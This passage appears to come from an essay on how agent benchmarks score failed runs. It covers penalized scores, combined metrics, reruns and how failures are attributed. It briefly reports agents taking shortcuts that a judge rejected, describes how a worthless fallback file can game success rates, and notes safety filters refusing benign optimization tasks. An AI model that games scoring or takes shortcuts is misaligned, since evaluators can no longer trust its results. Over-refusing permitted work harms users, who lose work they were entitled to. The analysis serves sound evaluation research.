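Giving a failed run the null predictor's score may seem too harsh, because a user whose agent crashes can do better than guess by training a standard model with a few lines of code. The simple models in Auto-MD-bench, small neural networks and boosted decision trees with fixed settings, averaged 0.487, higher than AIDE.

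Gijsbers and colleagues answer only part of this objection when they give their reasons for rejecting a random forest. They are right that a fallback takes time and that the failed program has already used its share. They also point out that many programs crashed beyond recovery, but this shows only that those programs could not have switched to a simple model themselves, and the user can still start a new program.

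A bigger problem is that this rule credits the agent with a model it didn't build. On Auto-MD-bench, an agent that failed all 45 runs would receive the simple models' average of 0.487 and beat AIDE, which never failed. AI Scientist v2's average rises to 0.477 because the models that replace its failures are better on average than the ones it built.

A benchmark can meet the objection by applying the fallback to every run. A careful user would train a simple model alongside the agent's, test both on held-out data, and keep the better one. A benchmark can imitate this by giving each run the agent's score or the simple model's, whichever is higher. A failed run then gets the same score as a model worse than the simple one, so an agent can't gain by failing. This measure makes sense for experienced users, but it doesn't show how good an agent's models are when they are worse than the simple one.

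*DA-Code* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark for data-analysis agents, has a similar scale. In its machine-learning tasks, a baseline result scores 0 and a chosen best result scores 1. Anything below the baseline also scores 0, so a failed run can't score lower than a working model that only matches the baseline.

Auto-MD-bench also cuts off scores at zero, but it sets zero at the null predictor's score. On the main sepsis task, AI Scientist v2 had two valid runs, with a mean score of 0.181 and a standard deviation of 0.256, so one must have scored about 0.36 and the other about zero, which is what a crash would have scored. The cut-off prevents results like AutoGluon's on the news articles, where a failure would have scored higher than a working program.

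A minimum score of zero may still be too generous to very bad models. A user notices immediately when a program crashes, but might put a bad sepsis model into use without realising that it is worse than guessing. A benchmark meant to measure that risk should let scores go below zero, even if a harmful model then ranks below a run that produced no model.

### A fixed penalty on an open-ended scale

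*NatureBench* (June 2026) reports how far agents fall short of the best published result, both with and without failures. For each test dataset, the gap is

(agent's result − published result) / |published result|,

with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better. A gap of 0 matches the published result, and a positive gap beats it. A test dataset with no valid submission receives −1.0, and so does a whole task if a judge rejects the agent's method. The table shows six of the 12 agents, named by their language models, and counts a score as valid if the judge accepted it.

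| Language model | Tasks with any score | Tasks with a valid score | Median gap, valid tasks | Median gap, all tasks | Mean gap, valid tasks | Mean gap, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 100.0% | −0.007 | −0.007 | −4.54 | −4.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | −0.061 | −0.061 | −2.02 | −2.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9% | 84.4% | +0.001 | −0.055 | −3.14 | −2.81 |
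| GLM-5.2 | 98.9% | 96.7% | −0.051 | −0.058 | −3.95 | −3.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.9% | 94.4% | −0.041 | −0.083 | −5.98 | −5.71 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.4% | 92.2% | −0.087 | −0.142 | −10.88 | −10.11 |

GPT-5.5 has the best median on valid tasks, slightly above Claude Opus 4.7, but it falls behind when its 14 tasks without a valid score count as −1.0. The judge rejected 13 of those 14 for taking shortcuts, so most of the penalty is not for broken programs.

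The means move in the opposite direction. Entering −1.0 for failed runs raises GPT-5.5's mean from −3.14 to −2.81, and every other agent with failures also improves. The intended penalty raises their means because their valid results average far below −1. An agent that submitted nothing on any task would have a mean of −1.00 and would beat all 12 agents, since the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged −2.02.

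This can happen because −1.0 has no fixed meaning either. For accuracy, a gap of −1 means the agent got every answer wrong. If the published accuracy is 0.90 on a task with two equally common classes, random guessing gets a gap of −0.44, so a failed run scores much worse than guessing. For an error metric, a gap of −1 means the agent's error is twice the published one. If the published error is 0.01 and the agent's is 0.50, the gap is −49, so a failed run would have scored much better.

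*NatureBench* relies mainly on the share of tasks on which an agent matches or clearly beats the published result, and uses the median as a secondary summary. Both work well with failures. A failed task counts as a miss in the share. The median depends on how many tasks failed but not on the exact penalty, as long as the penalty is below the median. Replacing −1.0 with −100 would leave every median in the table unchanged but make the means meaningless.

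### What agents gain from a fallback file

An agent can guard against failure by saving a simple submission at the start and replacing it only with a better one that passes the format check. In Auto-MD-bench, the simple submission can be the benchmark's example file of null predictions, which takes the agent no work to produce. Whether this helps depends on the score a failed run receives.

Let *q* be the probability that the agent's own submission is valid, *f* the score for a failed run and *b* the score of the fallback file. The fallback matters only when the agent would otherwise fail, so it changes the expected score by

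(1 − *q*) × (*b* − *f*).

An agent gains from saving the file if it scores more than a failure, and loses if it scores less. Suppose that an agent's submission is valid in 80% of runs and has an accuracy of 0.80. The task has two equally common classes, so null predictions score 0.50, and a simple trained model scores 0.70. The table shows the agent's average under each rule:

| Rule for a failed run | No fallback | Null predictions saved first | Simple model saved first |
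|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Zero | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Null predictor (0.50) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Simple trained baseline (0.70) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Penalty of −1 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

If failures score zero on raw accuracy, saving the null predictions raises the average by 0.10. The developers could get this gain by adding a line of code that copies the example file, although doing so does nothing for the user. The penalty of −1 triples the gain. If failures are left out, the same line lowers the average by 0.06, and an agent could raise its average by deleting any model that looked weak.

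Only the null-predictor rule gives the worthless file no credit. It still rewards an agent for saving a simple model that works, which would help the user. Zhou and colleagues instructed the Autoresearch agent to start with a deliberately simple model and check the file's format before trying to improve the model, and all 45 of its runs were valid. Codex didn't have those instructions and also had no invalid runs, so the instructions may not explain Autoresearch's result.

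In published results, AI Scientist v2 had 12 invalid runs. If it had submitted the example file in those runs, its success rate would have risen from 73.3% to 100%, its score on valid runs would have fallen from 0.467 to 0.355, and its penalized score would have stayed at 0.355. Under the null-predictor rule, this tactic can't raise the penalized score, but it can still raise the success rate, so a benchmark that reports a success rate should count an unchanged example file as a failure.

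The rule also affects how much risk an agent should take. Suppose the agent in the example can submit either a safe model with an accuracy of 0.70 or an ambitious one that scores 0.80 if it works. If failures score zero, the ambitious model is better only if it works more than 87.5% of the time. That threshold falls to 67% if failures receive the null predictor's score of 0.50, and rises to 94% if they receive a penalty of −1. If failures are left out, the agent should always submit the ambitious model.

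A threshold of 94% might suit a company that retrains its fraud detector every night and has to stop taking payments if the new model doesn't arrive. A failed run then loses the company money as well as leaving it without a new model, which justifies a score below the null predictor's. The size of the penalty should depend on how large that loss is compared with what better predictions are worth to the company. A data scientist who can restart the agent in the morning has no such loss.

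## Can success rate and model quality be combined in one number?

A benchmark can combine success rate and model quality in one number, but doing so sets how much better an agent's models must be to make up for its failed runs. Researchers have added the two measures, multiplied them, counted the runs that pass a threshold, or ranked the agents against each other. The product is the easiest to interpret because it equals the average score over all runs when failed runs score zero. A sum is harder to interpret. For example, one published comparison gave an agent 0.42 out of 1 on a task where it apparently built no usable model.

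### Adding the two measures

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Interpreter*, compared their agent with five others on machine-learning tasks from Kaggle. They summarized each result as a comprehensive score:

comprehensive score = 0.5 × completion rate + 0.5 × normalized performance score.

Each task comes with a list of steps. An agent gets two points for a step done as instructed, one for a step that worked but wasn't done as instructed, and none for a step that failed or never happened. The completion rate is the agent's points divided by the maximum, so it differs from the success rate in earlier sections. The normalized performance score is the raw score for metrics such as accuracy. For an error *s*, where lower is better, it is 1/(1 + *s*).

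The main results table gives only the comprehensive score, and the two components are in an appendix. Some of them are set side by side here:

| Agent | Task | Completion rate | Normalized performance | Comprehensive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAgent | Titanic survival | 0.83 | 0 | 0.42 |
| OpenInterpreter | Santander value prediction | 0.88 | 0 | 0.44 |
| AutoGen | Santander value prediction | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
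| OpenDevin | Santander value prediction | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| AutoGen | Average of seven tasks | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| OpenDevin | Average of seven tasks | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

A working model would almost never score exactly zero on the Titanic task, so XAgent's zero almost certainly means it had no usable model. It still earned 0.42 for the steps it completed. Across the seven tasks, XAgent averaged 0.45, of which about 0.31 came from the completion rate.

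AutoGen and OpenDevin have the same comprehensive score on the Santander task, although AutoGen's model performed much better. Averaged over the seven tasks, OpenDevin has the higher comprehensive score even though AutoGen's models are better. OpenDevin leads only because the completion rate makes up half of the score. If the completion rate had a weight of less than about a third, AutoGen would lead.

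Hong and colleagues also report comprehensive scores for open-ended tasks, such as building a small game. These tasks have no performance metric, so their comprehensive score is just the completion rate. Data Interpreter's 0.97 on the open-ended tasks and its 0.95 on the machine-learning tasks therefore measure different things.

Any weighted sum of a success rate *p* and a quality score *m* has the form

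*w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *m*.

One point of success rate then adds as much to the combined score as *w*/(1 − *w*) points of quality. With equal weights, a point of either adds the same amount, however good or bad the agent's models are.

How much a model must improve to gain a point of quality depends on how the benchmark rescales its metrics. *I-MCTS* (2025), which presents an agent that searches through many possible programs, converts an error *s* to 1/(1 + log(1 + *s*)) instead of 1/(1 + *s*). The table below shows, for each formula, how many points of success rate would raise an equally weighted sum of success rate and quality as much as halving the error would, using natural logarithms.

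| Change in error | Using 1/(1 + *s*) | Using 1/(1 + log(1 + *s*)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.5 | 16.7 points | 12.1 points |
| 10 to 5 | 7.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 100 to 50 | 1.0 point | 2.5 points |

As with iML's scores, the units matter. Halving an error can count as much as a 17-point gain in success rate when the error is recorded in metres, but only as much as a one-point gain when the same error is recorded in centimetres.

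### Multiplying them

Suppose Agent E produces a valid result in 80% of runs, with an average quality of 0.80. Agent F always produces one, with an average quality of 0.62.

| | Success rate | Quality of valid results | Equally weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Agent F | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

F has the higher sum, but E has the higher product. In ten runs, E would typically produce eight models with an average score of 0.80 and fail twice. If a failure scores zero, the ten runs total 6.4, an average of 0.64 per run. This is the penalized score from earlier, *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, with *f* = 0.

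Under the same formula, F has the higher average only if *f* is below −0.10, because 0.64 + 0.2 × (−0.10) = 0.62. Anyone who agrees with the sum in ranking F higher must therefore think that a failed run is worse than a model that scores zero. That may be true for some users, but a benchmark based on this view should state it as a penalty.

The sum also gives strange results at the extremes. An agent with one valid run in ten and a quality of 0.90 gets 0.50, the same as an agent that always submits something but scores zero every time. Multiplying success rate by quality gives 0.09 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

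When the score is the success rate multiplied by average model quality, a higher success rate adds more for agents with better models. Raising the success rate by ten percentage points adds 0.08 to the score of an agent whose models average 0.80, but only 0.03 if they average 0.30. This is reasonable, since each additional successful run delivers one more model of that quality. In the equally weighted sum, the gain is 0.05 for both agents.

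The product assumes that a failure should score zero. If the quality scores in the example are accuracies on a task with two equally common classes, a null predictor scores 0.50. Giving failures that score instead of zero raises the penalized scores to 0.74 for E and 0.62 for F, and E's lead grows from 0.02 to 0.12. Researchers can avoid this problem if they first rescale each metric, as Auto-MD-bench does, and then multiply. They should also multiply within each task before averaging, because the product of two benchmark-wide averages ignores any link between failure and difficulty, like the one in AI Scientist v2's results.

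Even when calculated correctly, the product of success rate and quality can give very different agents the same score. An agent with a 50% success rate and a quality of 0.90 scores 0.45, and so does one with a 90% success rate and a quality of 0.50. A user who can restart a failed run would want the first agent because its models are better. A user who has only one chance before a deadline, and just needs something better than the current system, might prefer the second.

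### Counting the runs that pass a threshold

Many benchmarks avoid the question of what a failure is worth by counting the runs that reach a set standard. MLE-bench's medal rate works this way, and so does the older MLAgentBench, where an agent succeeds if it improves on a baseline by 10%. The formula is

*p* × (share of valid runs that reach the threshold).

Any value of *f* below the threshold gives the same result, so nobody has to choose one. However, a crash and a near miss count the same. Two agents that each win medals in half their runs both have a medal rate of 50%, even if one crashes in the rest and the other narrowly misses a medal in the rest.

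The choice of threshold can also decide the winner. Jia, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Adaptive ML Benchmarks*, built a benchmark called TAM Bench from past data-science competitions. They ran AIDE once on each of 18 tasks with GPT-4.1 and once with DeepSeek-V3, both now old models. For each valid submission they worked out the place it would have taken on the competition's leaderboard. These counts come from their task-by-task results:

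| Standard | Tasks reaching it, GPT-4.1 | Tasks reaching it, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of the leaderboard | 0 | 1 |
| Top 30% | 1 | 2 |
| Top 60% | 1 | 3 |
| Top 70% | 3 | 3 |
| Top 80% | 5 | 4 |
| Top 90% | 9 | 4 |
| Any valid submission | 11 | 5 |

(The paper's summary table gives GPT-4.1 a valid-submission rate of 56%, which is ten tasks rather than eleven.) DeepSeek-V3 does better under demanding standards and GPT-4.1 under lenient ones. With so few tasks and one run on each, the small differences at the top of the table could easily be luck, but GPT-4.1's lead at the bottom is large.

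A **performance profile** is a curve that shows the share of tasks on which an agent reached each quality threshold. A failed run doesn't reach even the lowest threshold, so the curve stops rising at the agent's success rate. Here it would end at 11/18 for GPT-4.1 and 5/18 for DeepSeek-V3. The curve shows both reliability and quality without assigning a score to failed runs.

Performance profiles come from research comparing the speed of optimization programs. Researchers divide each program's solving time by the fastest program's time on the same problem, then plot the share of problems each program solved within one, two or more times the best time. Because the ratio depends on the fastest program, adding a new program can change the other programs' curves. Measuring against a fixed standard, such as a place on a leaderboard, avoids this.

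If one agent's curve is above another's at every level, that agent has the higher average on any scale that gives better results higher scores and failures the lowest score. When the curves cross, as they do for these two models, which one ranks higher depends on how much more the scale rewards very good results than mediocre ones.

### Ranking the agents

TAM Bench reports average leaderboard place as a percentage, where lower is better. AIDE averaged 87% with GPT-4.1 and 86% with DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better despite failing on 13 of 18 tasks. Jia and colleagues suggest that its advantage may be biased towards the tasks on which it succeeded, which could happen if the average left out its failures.

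The task results suggest another explanation, that the published averages already include the failures and DeepSeek-V3 does well in spite of them. The valid submissions alone would average 78% for GPT-4.1 and 50% for DeepSeek-V3. The published 87% and 86% result only if every failure counts as 100%, or last place.

It does so partly because GPT-4.1's working submissions were often barely better than failures. On a taxi-fare task, for example, GPT-4.1 finished at 98%. DeepSeek-V3 also took first place in a COVID vaccine competition, where GPT-4.1 finished at 80%. Without that competition, DeepSeek-V3's average would be 91% and GPT-4.1's would still be 87%.

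When failures count as 100%, the average place is one minus the area under the performance profile. This area is 0.133 for GPT-4.1 and 0.138 for DeepSeek-V3, so their average places are almost the same even though their curves have quite different shapes.

Counting a failure as last place gives an agent little reason to submit a worthless file. When OpenHands submitted predictions that scored zero on a product-recommendation task, it received 100%, the same as a failed run. The rule works less well if researchers rank only the agents in the study, because an agent that submits random guesses then rises above every agent that crashed, which can be a gain of several places. Giving failed runs the null predictor's score before ranking removes this gain.

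Researchers also need a rule for ties. Suppose five agents attempt a task and four fail. The four could all take second place, share the average of the remaining places (3.5), or all take fifth. An agent that fails alone takes fifth place under any of these rules. If failed agents share the best remaining place, the penalty for failing is smallest on tasks where most agents fail. Readers can't easily interpret an average rank without knowing which rule was used.

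Clinical trials have a similar method, called the **worst-rank rule**. Researchers rank patients who died below every patient who survived, then compare the two treatment groups with a test that uses only the ranks. Some versions rank early deaths below later ones. This avoids putting a number on death, but it assumes that death is worse than any outcome a survivor can have. The equivalent assumption for agents, that a failed run is worse than any working model, is less secure, as the bad sepsis model showed.

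With this rule, two agents can be compared by the probability that a random run of Agent A beats a random run of Agent B on the same task. Let *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ be their success rates, and let *q* be the probability that A's model is better when both runs are valid. If two failures count as half a win each, the probability is

*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ᵦ) + *p*ₐ*p*ᵦ*q* + ½(1 − *p*ₐ)(1 − *p*ᵦ).

The first term covers runs where only B fails, the second those where both succeed, and the third those where both fail.

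The worst-rank rule settles the comparison of AIDE and Agentomics-ML on the five DNA datasets, which the bounds in an earlier section left open. Unlike the bounds, it compares what each agent delivered. AIDE had so few valid runs that it would have won only 14% of comparisons, averaged over the five datasets, even if all its working models had beaten every working Agentomics-ML model on the same dataset (*q* = 1). It would have won 52% on the promoters, 20% on the open chromatin data, and none on the other three.

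An agent with a win probability of 14% may lose because it crashes or because its models are bad, and the number doesn't distinguish between the two. Win probability also doesn't measure the size of each win, so an agent can score well by being slightly better most of the time, even if it is occasionally disastrous.

### Charging a failure in time

Researchers who compare programs for solving logic and scheduling problems often measure speed, and a program that hits the time limit has no solving time. Their usual answer is **penalized average runtime**, which charges each failure a multiple *k* of the time limit *T*:

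*p* × (average time when successful) + (1 − *p*) × *k* × *T*.

A common choice is *k* = 10, which gives a measure called PAR10. Like *f* in a penalized score, the multiplier can determine how programs rank. Suppose the limit is 60 minutes. Program G solves 90% of problems in an average of 20 minutes, and Program H solves 95% in an average of 40 minutes.

| Charge for a failure | Program G | Program H |
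|---|---|---|
| The time limit (*k* = 1) | 24 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Twice the limit (*k* = 2) | 30 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Ten times the limit (*k* = 10) | 78 minutes | 68 minutes |

G ranks ahead of H for any multiplier below about 6.7 and behind it for any higher one. The measure's name at least states the multiplier, so a reader who sees "PAR10" knows that each failure counted as ten times the time limit.

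The method would suit machine-learning agents if a benchmark measured how long an agent takes to reach a given quality, such as the accuracy of a standard model. A run that crashes and a run that never reaches that quality would receive the same penalty. The method would not measure the quality of the final model, because it treats all models above the target as equal.

### Listing failures separately

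Another option is to report the two measures separately. Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *AutoGluon-Tabular*, tested their own program, AutoGluon, against five other automated machine-learning programs. For each competitor, a table of results on 39 datasets with four hours of training lists the numbers of datasets on which it beat AutoGluon, lost to it and failed. The table also gives two ways of turning these counts into a win rate.

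| Program | Wins | Losses | Failures | Win rate, failures left out | Win rate, failures counted as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCP-Tables | 5 | 20 | 14 | 20% | 13% |
| TPOT | 6 | 27 | 5 | 18% | 16% |
| auto-sklearn | 6 | 27 | 6 | 18% | 15% |
| H2O AutoML | 4 | 26 | 8 | 13% | 11% |
| Auto-WEKA | 4 | 28 | 6 | 13% | 11% |

GCP-Tables, a commercial service from Google, has the highest win rate if its failures are left out, and falls behind TPOT and auto-sklearn if they count as losses. A difference of one win is too small to show which program is better. But the failures have their own column, so readers can see both results and decide for themselves whether a failure should count as a loss.

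The average ranks and losses in the same table cover only the datasets and folds on which all six programs ran, so they don't reflect that AutoGluon failed on one dataset and GCP-Tables on 14. In a second test, on 11 Kaggle competitions, four of the programs had six failures among them, so Erickson and colleagues dropped four competitions from the averages. AutoGluon completed all 11, an advantage in reliability that its average rank does not show.

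### Should there be one headline number?

People choosing an agent need to rank the candidates, and a table with several columns leaves that to them. It also lets developers emphasize whichever column favors their system. A benchmark that fixes a formula for combining the columns before anyone runs an agent prevents much of this. Developers who train agents by trial and error have to combine the measures, because the training method needs a single reward for each run. The reward in the synthetic sandbox described earlier was effectively a weighted sum, with up to 30% given for producing a valid file.

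The objection to a single number is that users differ in how much model quality they would trade for a higher success rate. A data scientist who can restart a failed agent in the morning can tolerate more failures than a company that retrains its fraud detector every night, so the two should not rank agents by the same formula. The problem grows as a benchmark merges more measures. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) combines 17 metrics into a total score between 0 and 1. One agent in that study, built on DeepSeek-R1, matched the best models on plan quality, although its task success rate was 66% lower. If a total score gives any weight to planning, good plans partly offset such an agent's unfinished tasks.

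A single number is easiest to defend when it is the average result that a clearly described user would get. The penalized score meets this standard if the benchmark's designers explain their choice of *f*, and a threshold rate meets it if the threshold marks a real requirement, such as beating the model already in use. An equally weighted sum is hard to defend this way, because few people could say why a point of success rate should always be worth the same as a point of accuracy.

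A benchmark can publish a combined number alongside its components. If the results include each task's success rate and score on valid runs, readers can recalculate the ranking with their own value of *f*, which they can't do from the combined number alone. AutoGen and OpenDevin both scored 0.73 on Santander, which would have looked like a tie if Hong and colleagues had not printed the components in their appendix.

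## Which failures should be charged to the agent?

A benchmark should charge a failed run to the agent when the model or its framework caused the failure. This includes running out of time or memory under limits that the researchers set in advance. If the fault would have stopped any agent, as when a cloud machine disappears, the researchers should repeat the run and keep the new result whatever it is. Researchers disagree about several cases between these two, including time-outs, providers that refuse a request, and frameworks that can't read what the model wrote. How they classify these cases can change an agent's score by several points.

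### Causes and counts

A run can fail because of the model, the framework, the company that hosts the model, the machine or the benchmark's scoring program. Some failures are easy to assign. For example, AI Scientist v2's malformed files on Auto-MD-bench count against the agent, because the agent had a program for checking them.

The cause of a failure matters because it can change both the number of valid runs and the total they are divided by to get the success rate. Suppose that of an agent's 100 runs, 70 are valid, 12 crash because of the agent's code, 10 stop when the provider's service goes down, and 8 produce good files that a faulty scorer rejects.

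- If every failure counts, the success rate is 70/100, or 70%.
- If the researchers leave out the ten outages and eight scorer faults, it is 70/82, or 85%.
- If they repair the scorer, which then accepts all eight files, and repeat the ten interrupted runs, nine of which work, it is 87/100, or 87%.

The agent wrote the same code in all three cases.

### How one benchmark keeps its accounts

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of program optimization, has detailed rules for sorting failures. The agent receives a working scientific program and has eight hours to make it faster. Its score is the share of the original running time it saves, provided the output is still correct. A failed run scores zero, the same as returning the original program unchanged.

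In the first version of the benchmark, eight agents ran three times on each of 32 tasks, for 768 scored runs. None of these runs scored zero because of an infrastructure fault. When a fault interrupted a run, the researchers did not score the interrupted run, and either continued it or started a new one. Four more agents ran once per task, and for one of them, Kimi K3, the scored run was a continuation of an interrupted run on 16 of the 32 tasks. Interruptions are therefore too common to treat as a minor detail, at least for some models.

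The second version, from November 2026, has a written rule for failed runs. The researchers repeat a run if the cloud job disappears, the software environment fails to build, or the provider's service still fails after automatic retries. They count a run against the agent if it gives incorrect output, exhausts its memory, exceeds the model's limit on text or runs out of time. After a time-out, the scoring program still tests whatever the agent left behind, so the run can score above zero.

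Liu and colleagues treat faults in the scorer differently. They removed the same three tasks for all agents because the scoring programs could not measure running time properly or had no usable baseline. Every submission to those tasks scored zero, so removing them could not favor one agent over another. Dropping a task because one agent's good work scored zero would be harder to defend, unless the researchers also checked the scorer on the other agents' work.

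### Why reruns must ignore the score

Repeating a run gives the same success rate, on average, as leaving it out. For one task, let *s* be the probability that a run succeeds, *c* the probability that it fails in a way that counts, and *e* the probability that it fails in a way that the rules excuse. The three add up to 1. If researchers repeat excused runs until none remain, the expected success rate is

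*s* / (*s* + *c*) = *s* / (1 − *e*).

Dropping the excused runs would give the same rate, but repeating them keeps the number of results the same for every task. If every failure counted, the rate would be *s*.

This calculation assumes that researchers excuse runs based only on what went wrong. If they look at the score first, they bias the result. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and the logs of a fifth of its runs show a brief network problem that did not affect the outcome. If researchers keep the successful runs among these and repeat the failed ones, they repeat 8% of all runs. Since 60% of the repeated runs succeed, the reported success rate rises to 64.8%. Each decision to repeat a run looks reasonable because the log shows a network problem.

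Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the replacement run in advance and using its result whatever it is. They also publish every run, including those they replaced, so that others can check the decisions.

Regrading should cover passes as well as failures. Liu and colleagues took 173 finished programs and scored each one twice more, without changing the programs or the checks. For ten programs, the two gradings disagreed on whether the program was correct. In seven of these, the numerical output was within the permitted error once and outside it once, and in the other three the program failed to run once. Regrading only the failures would turn some of them into passes without turning any passes into failures.

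### Crashes that depend on what the agent tried

A memory error often results from the agent's choice of a large model, though it can look like a fault in the machine. Benchmarks that excuse errors with this cause leave out runs in which the agent took a risk and failed.

Suppose Agent J makes ten runs on a task with two equally common classes. In five runs it trains a small network that scores 0.70. In the other five it tries a large network, which runs out of memory four times and scores 0.90 once. Agent K always trains the small network.

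| Treatment of J's four memory errors | J's success rate | J's average score | K's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse them as infrastructure faults | 100% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Count them, with the null predictor's score of 0.50 | 60% | 0.64 | 0.70 |

J leads if the researchers excuse the errors, although a user would be better off with K. Repeating J's failed runs would not correct this, because J could keep trying the large network without penalty until one fitted or it chose the small one.

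The same problem arises with real systems. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents six tasks in building the systems behind new AI agents. One task was to write software that runs a large language model for many users on four graphics processors. Six of the 11 submissions scored zero, two of them after running out of memory. The other five agents built working systems on the same hardware, so the memory limit did not make the task impossible, and both out-of-memory failures rightly count against the agents.

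Some memory errors come from the machine, for instance when another job uses memory that the benchmark had allocated to the agent. Researchers can check by running the same program again with the full amount available. If the program still exceeds the limit, the agent is responsible.

Time limits raise the same issue, and one prominent leaderboard does not count timeouts as failures. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 60 software engineering tasks, with three attempts per task and five hours per attempt. They discard any attempt that reaches the time limit or ends in an agent or infrastructure error, even if it already has a grade, and run it again. If no new attempt produces a valid grade, they leave the attempt out of the pass rate.

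This rule suits a test of engineering judgment if time-outs are rare and come mostly from slow connections. It inflates the pass rate of an agent that often works too slowly. If an agent passes 30% of its attempts, fails 30% and runs out of time in 40%, its published pass rate would be 50%. The leaderboard does not show how often time-outs affect pass rates. One model, Inkling 2 Small, has a pass rate of 14.1%, which can't come from a full set of 180 attempts, since 25 passes would give 13.9% and 26 would give 14.4%. Heiner and colleagues infer that the rate covers fewer attempts, but the leaderboard does not list how many.

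### When the provider refuses

Unlike an outage, a refusal is usually related to the task. A safety filter reacts to what the user asked for or what the agent wrote, so a second run may trigger it again. *FrontierCS 2* counts the two refused runs of Gemini 4 Argon as failures. The agent ran once on each of 48 tasks and passed fewer than half, so leaving out the refusals would raise its pass rate by about two points at most.

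The effect is larger in Accelerate Bench, where the provider's filter stopped three runs of Claude Opus 5.5 after flagging them as cybersecurity or biology, although the tasks were only to speed up scientific programs. The agent scores 59.4% when those runs count as zeros, compared with 65.6% on the other 29 tasks alone.

Excluding the refused tasks also narrows the gap between Opus and the leading agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet scores 67.4% on all 32 tasks and, judging from the published figures, about 68% on the 29 that Opus could finish. Its lead over Opus is 8 points if the refusals count and between 2 and 3 points if those tasks are excluded for both agents.

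The test setup was partly responsible for these failures. Claude Code, the framework in these runs, normally sends a flagged request to an older Claude model and continues the session. The researchers' own software sent every request to Opus 5.5, which prevented the switch and ended the runs. An ordinary user of Claude Code would probably have received a program. Liu and colleagues estimate that Opus would have scored 65.2% with a fallback, using Sonnet's results on the three tasks in place of the older models' results.

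According to Liu and colleagues, the testing company Vals AI publishes two scores, one that includes the fallback model's work and one that counts refusals as failures. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, treats an attempt that the fallback model finished like any other. Publishing both scores is better because a buyer wants to know what the whole service delivers, while a researcher studying Opus 5.5 should not credit it with another model's work.

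### A malformed command ends the run

The hardest case in Singularity-Bench comes from a task that gave agents 12 hours to train a language model from scratch. Ten of the 11 agents produced one, but the model MiniMax M3, running in the Codex framework, did not. After 53 minutes it wrote a tool call, the structured text that asks a framework to run a command, in the wrong format. Codex treated the call as ordinary text and ended the session. Training stopped before the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), so there was nothing to score.

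On one reading, the failure is the agent's, because the agent includes the framework. Anyone who used this model and framework for this job would have received nothing. The model wrote the faulty command, and the framework could not recover from it. The agent had also gone 53 minutes without saving its work, and an early checkpoint might have given the scorer something to test.

The other reading is that the result is weak evidence about whether MiniMax M3 can train a language model. Training was under way when the framework misread one message. If the framework had replied with an error, MiniMax M3 might have sent a corrected command a few seconds later. In Claude Code, MiniMax M3 trained a model with 607 million parameters that made better predictions than two other agents' models.

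The zero is a fair result for MiniMax M3 in Codex but not a fair measure of the model alone, so a leaderboard that lists only model names would mislead its readers. Each agent ran only once on the task, so the results can't show whether this failure happens in one run out of two or one out of fifty.

Zhou and colleagues divide each agent's result by that of a system built by human experts, then average over the six tasks, counting a failure as zero. MiniMax M3 scores 0.223 in Codex and 0.607 in Claude Code. If it had trained as good a language model in Codex as it did in Claude Code, its Codex score would have risen by 0.14 to about 0.36. Even with that large gain, it would still have come last, just behind GLM 5.3 in Codex at 0.373.

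GLM 5.3 lost a task in a similar way. It was building a new agent framework in Codex when a tool call broke off partway. The fragment corrupted Codex's record of the session, and the run ended with only the starter code. In Claude Code, the same model built a framework that scored 0.348 on this task, against 0.438 for the human-built one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better in Codex, scoring 0.697 overall against 0.487 in Claude Code, so Codex is not worse for every model.

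Error messages can also point to the wrong cause. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working in Codex, built a framework that correctly refused to run an incomplete tool call but copied the invalid text into the conversation. The provider's service then rejected every later request. Two test runs ended this way, and in a simple log both would look like provider failures. Excusing every provider error would therefore excuse this bug too.

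### Stopping properly, handing over and being right

To separate the effects of models and frameworks, researchers have to test several of each in every combination. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models and four frameworks on six benchmarks of software repair, office work and other tasks. It recorded three results for each run: whether the agent stopped by itself without a time-out or crash (normal termination), whether the scoring program could use what the agent left (valid handoff), and the benchmark's usual score (correctness).

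Their main measure of reliability is the share of runs that terminate normally and produce a valid handoff. This is stricter than the success rate used so far, which ignores how a run ended. The table gives the percentages for 45 difficult software repairs, with four runs per repair for each combination.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
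| MiniMax M3 | 47.8% | 95.0% | 87.2% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 25.6% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 80.6% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 98.3% |

Codex CLI looks unreliable with Kimi but almost perfect with Qwen, and Kimi looks dependable in OpenCode. DeepSeek does well in all four frameworks, so a model can learn to work with different frameworks, or at least with these.

The stage at which runs fail depends on the framework and the task. With DeepAgents, almost ten times as many runs failed because of abnormal endings as because of bad handoffs, while with Codex CLI the two numbers were about equal. Bad handoffs occurred mainly on the two benchmarks that require a particular kind of file, either a software patch or a document in a specified place.

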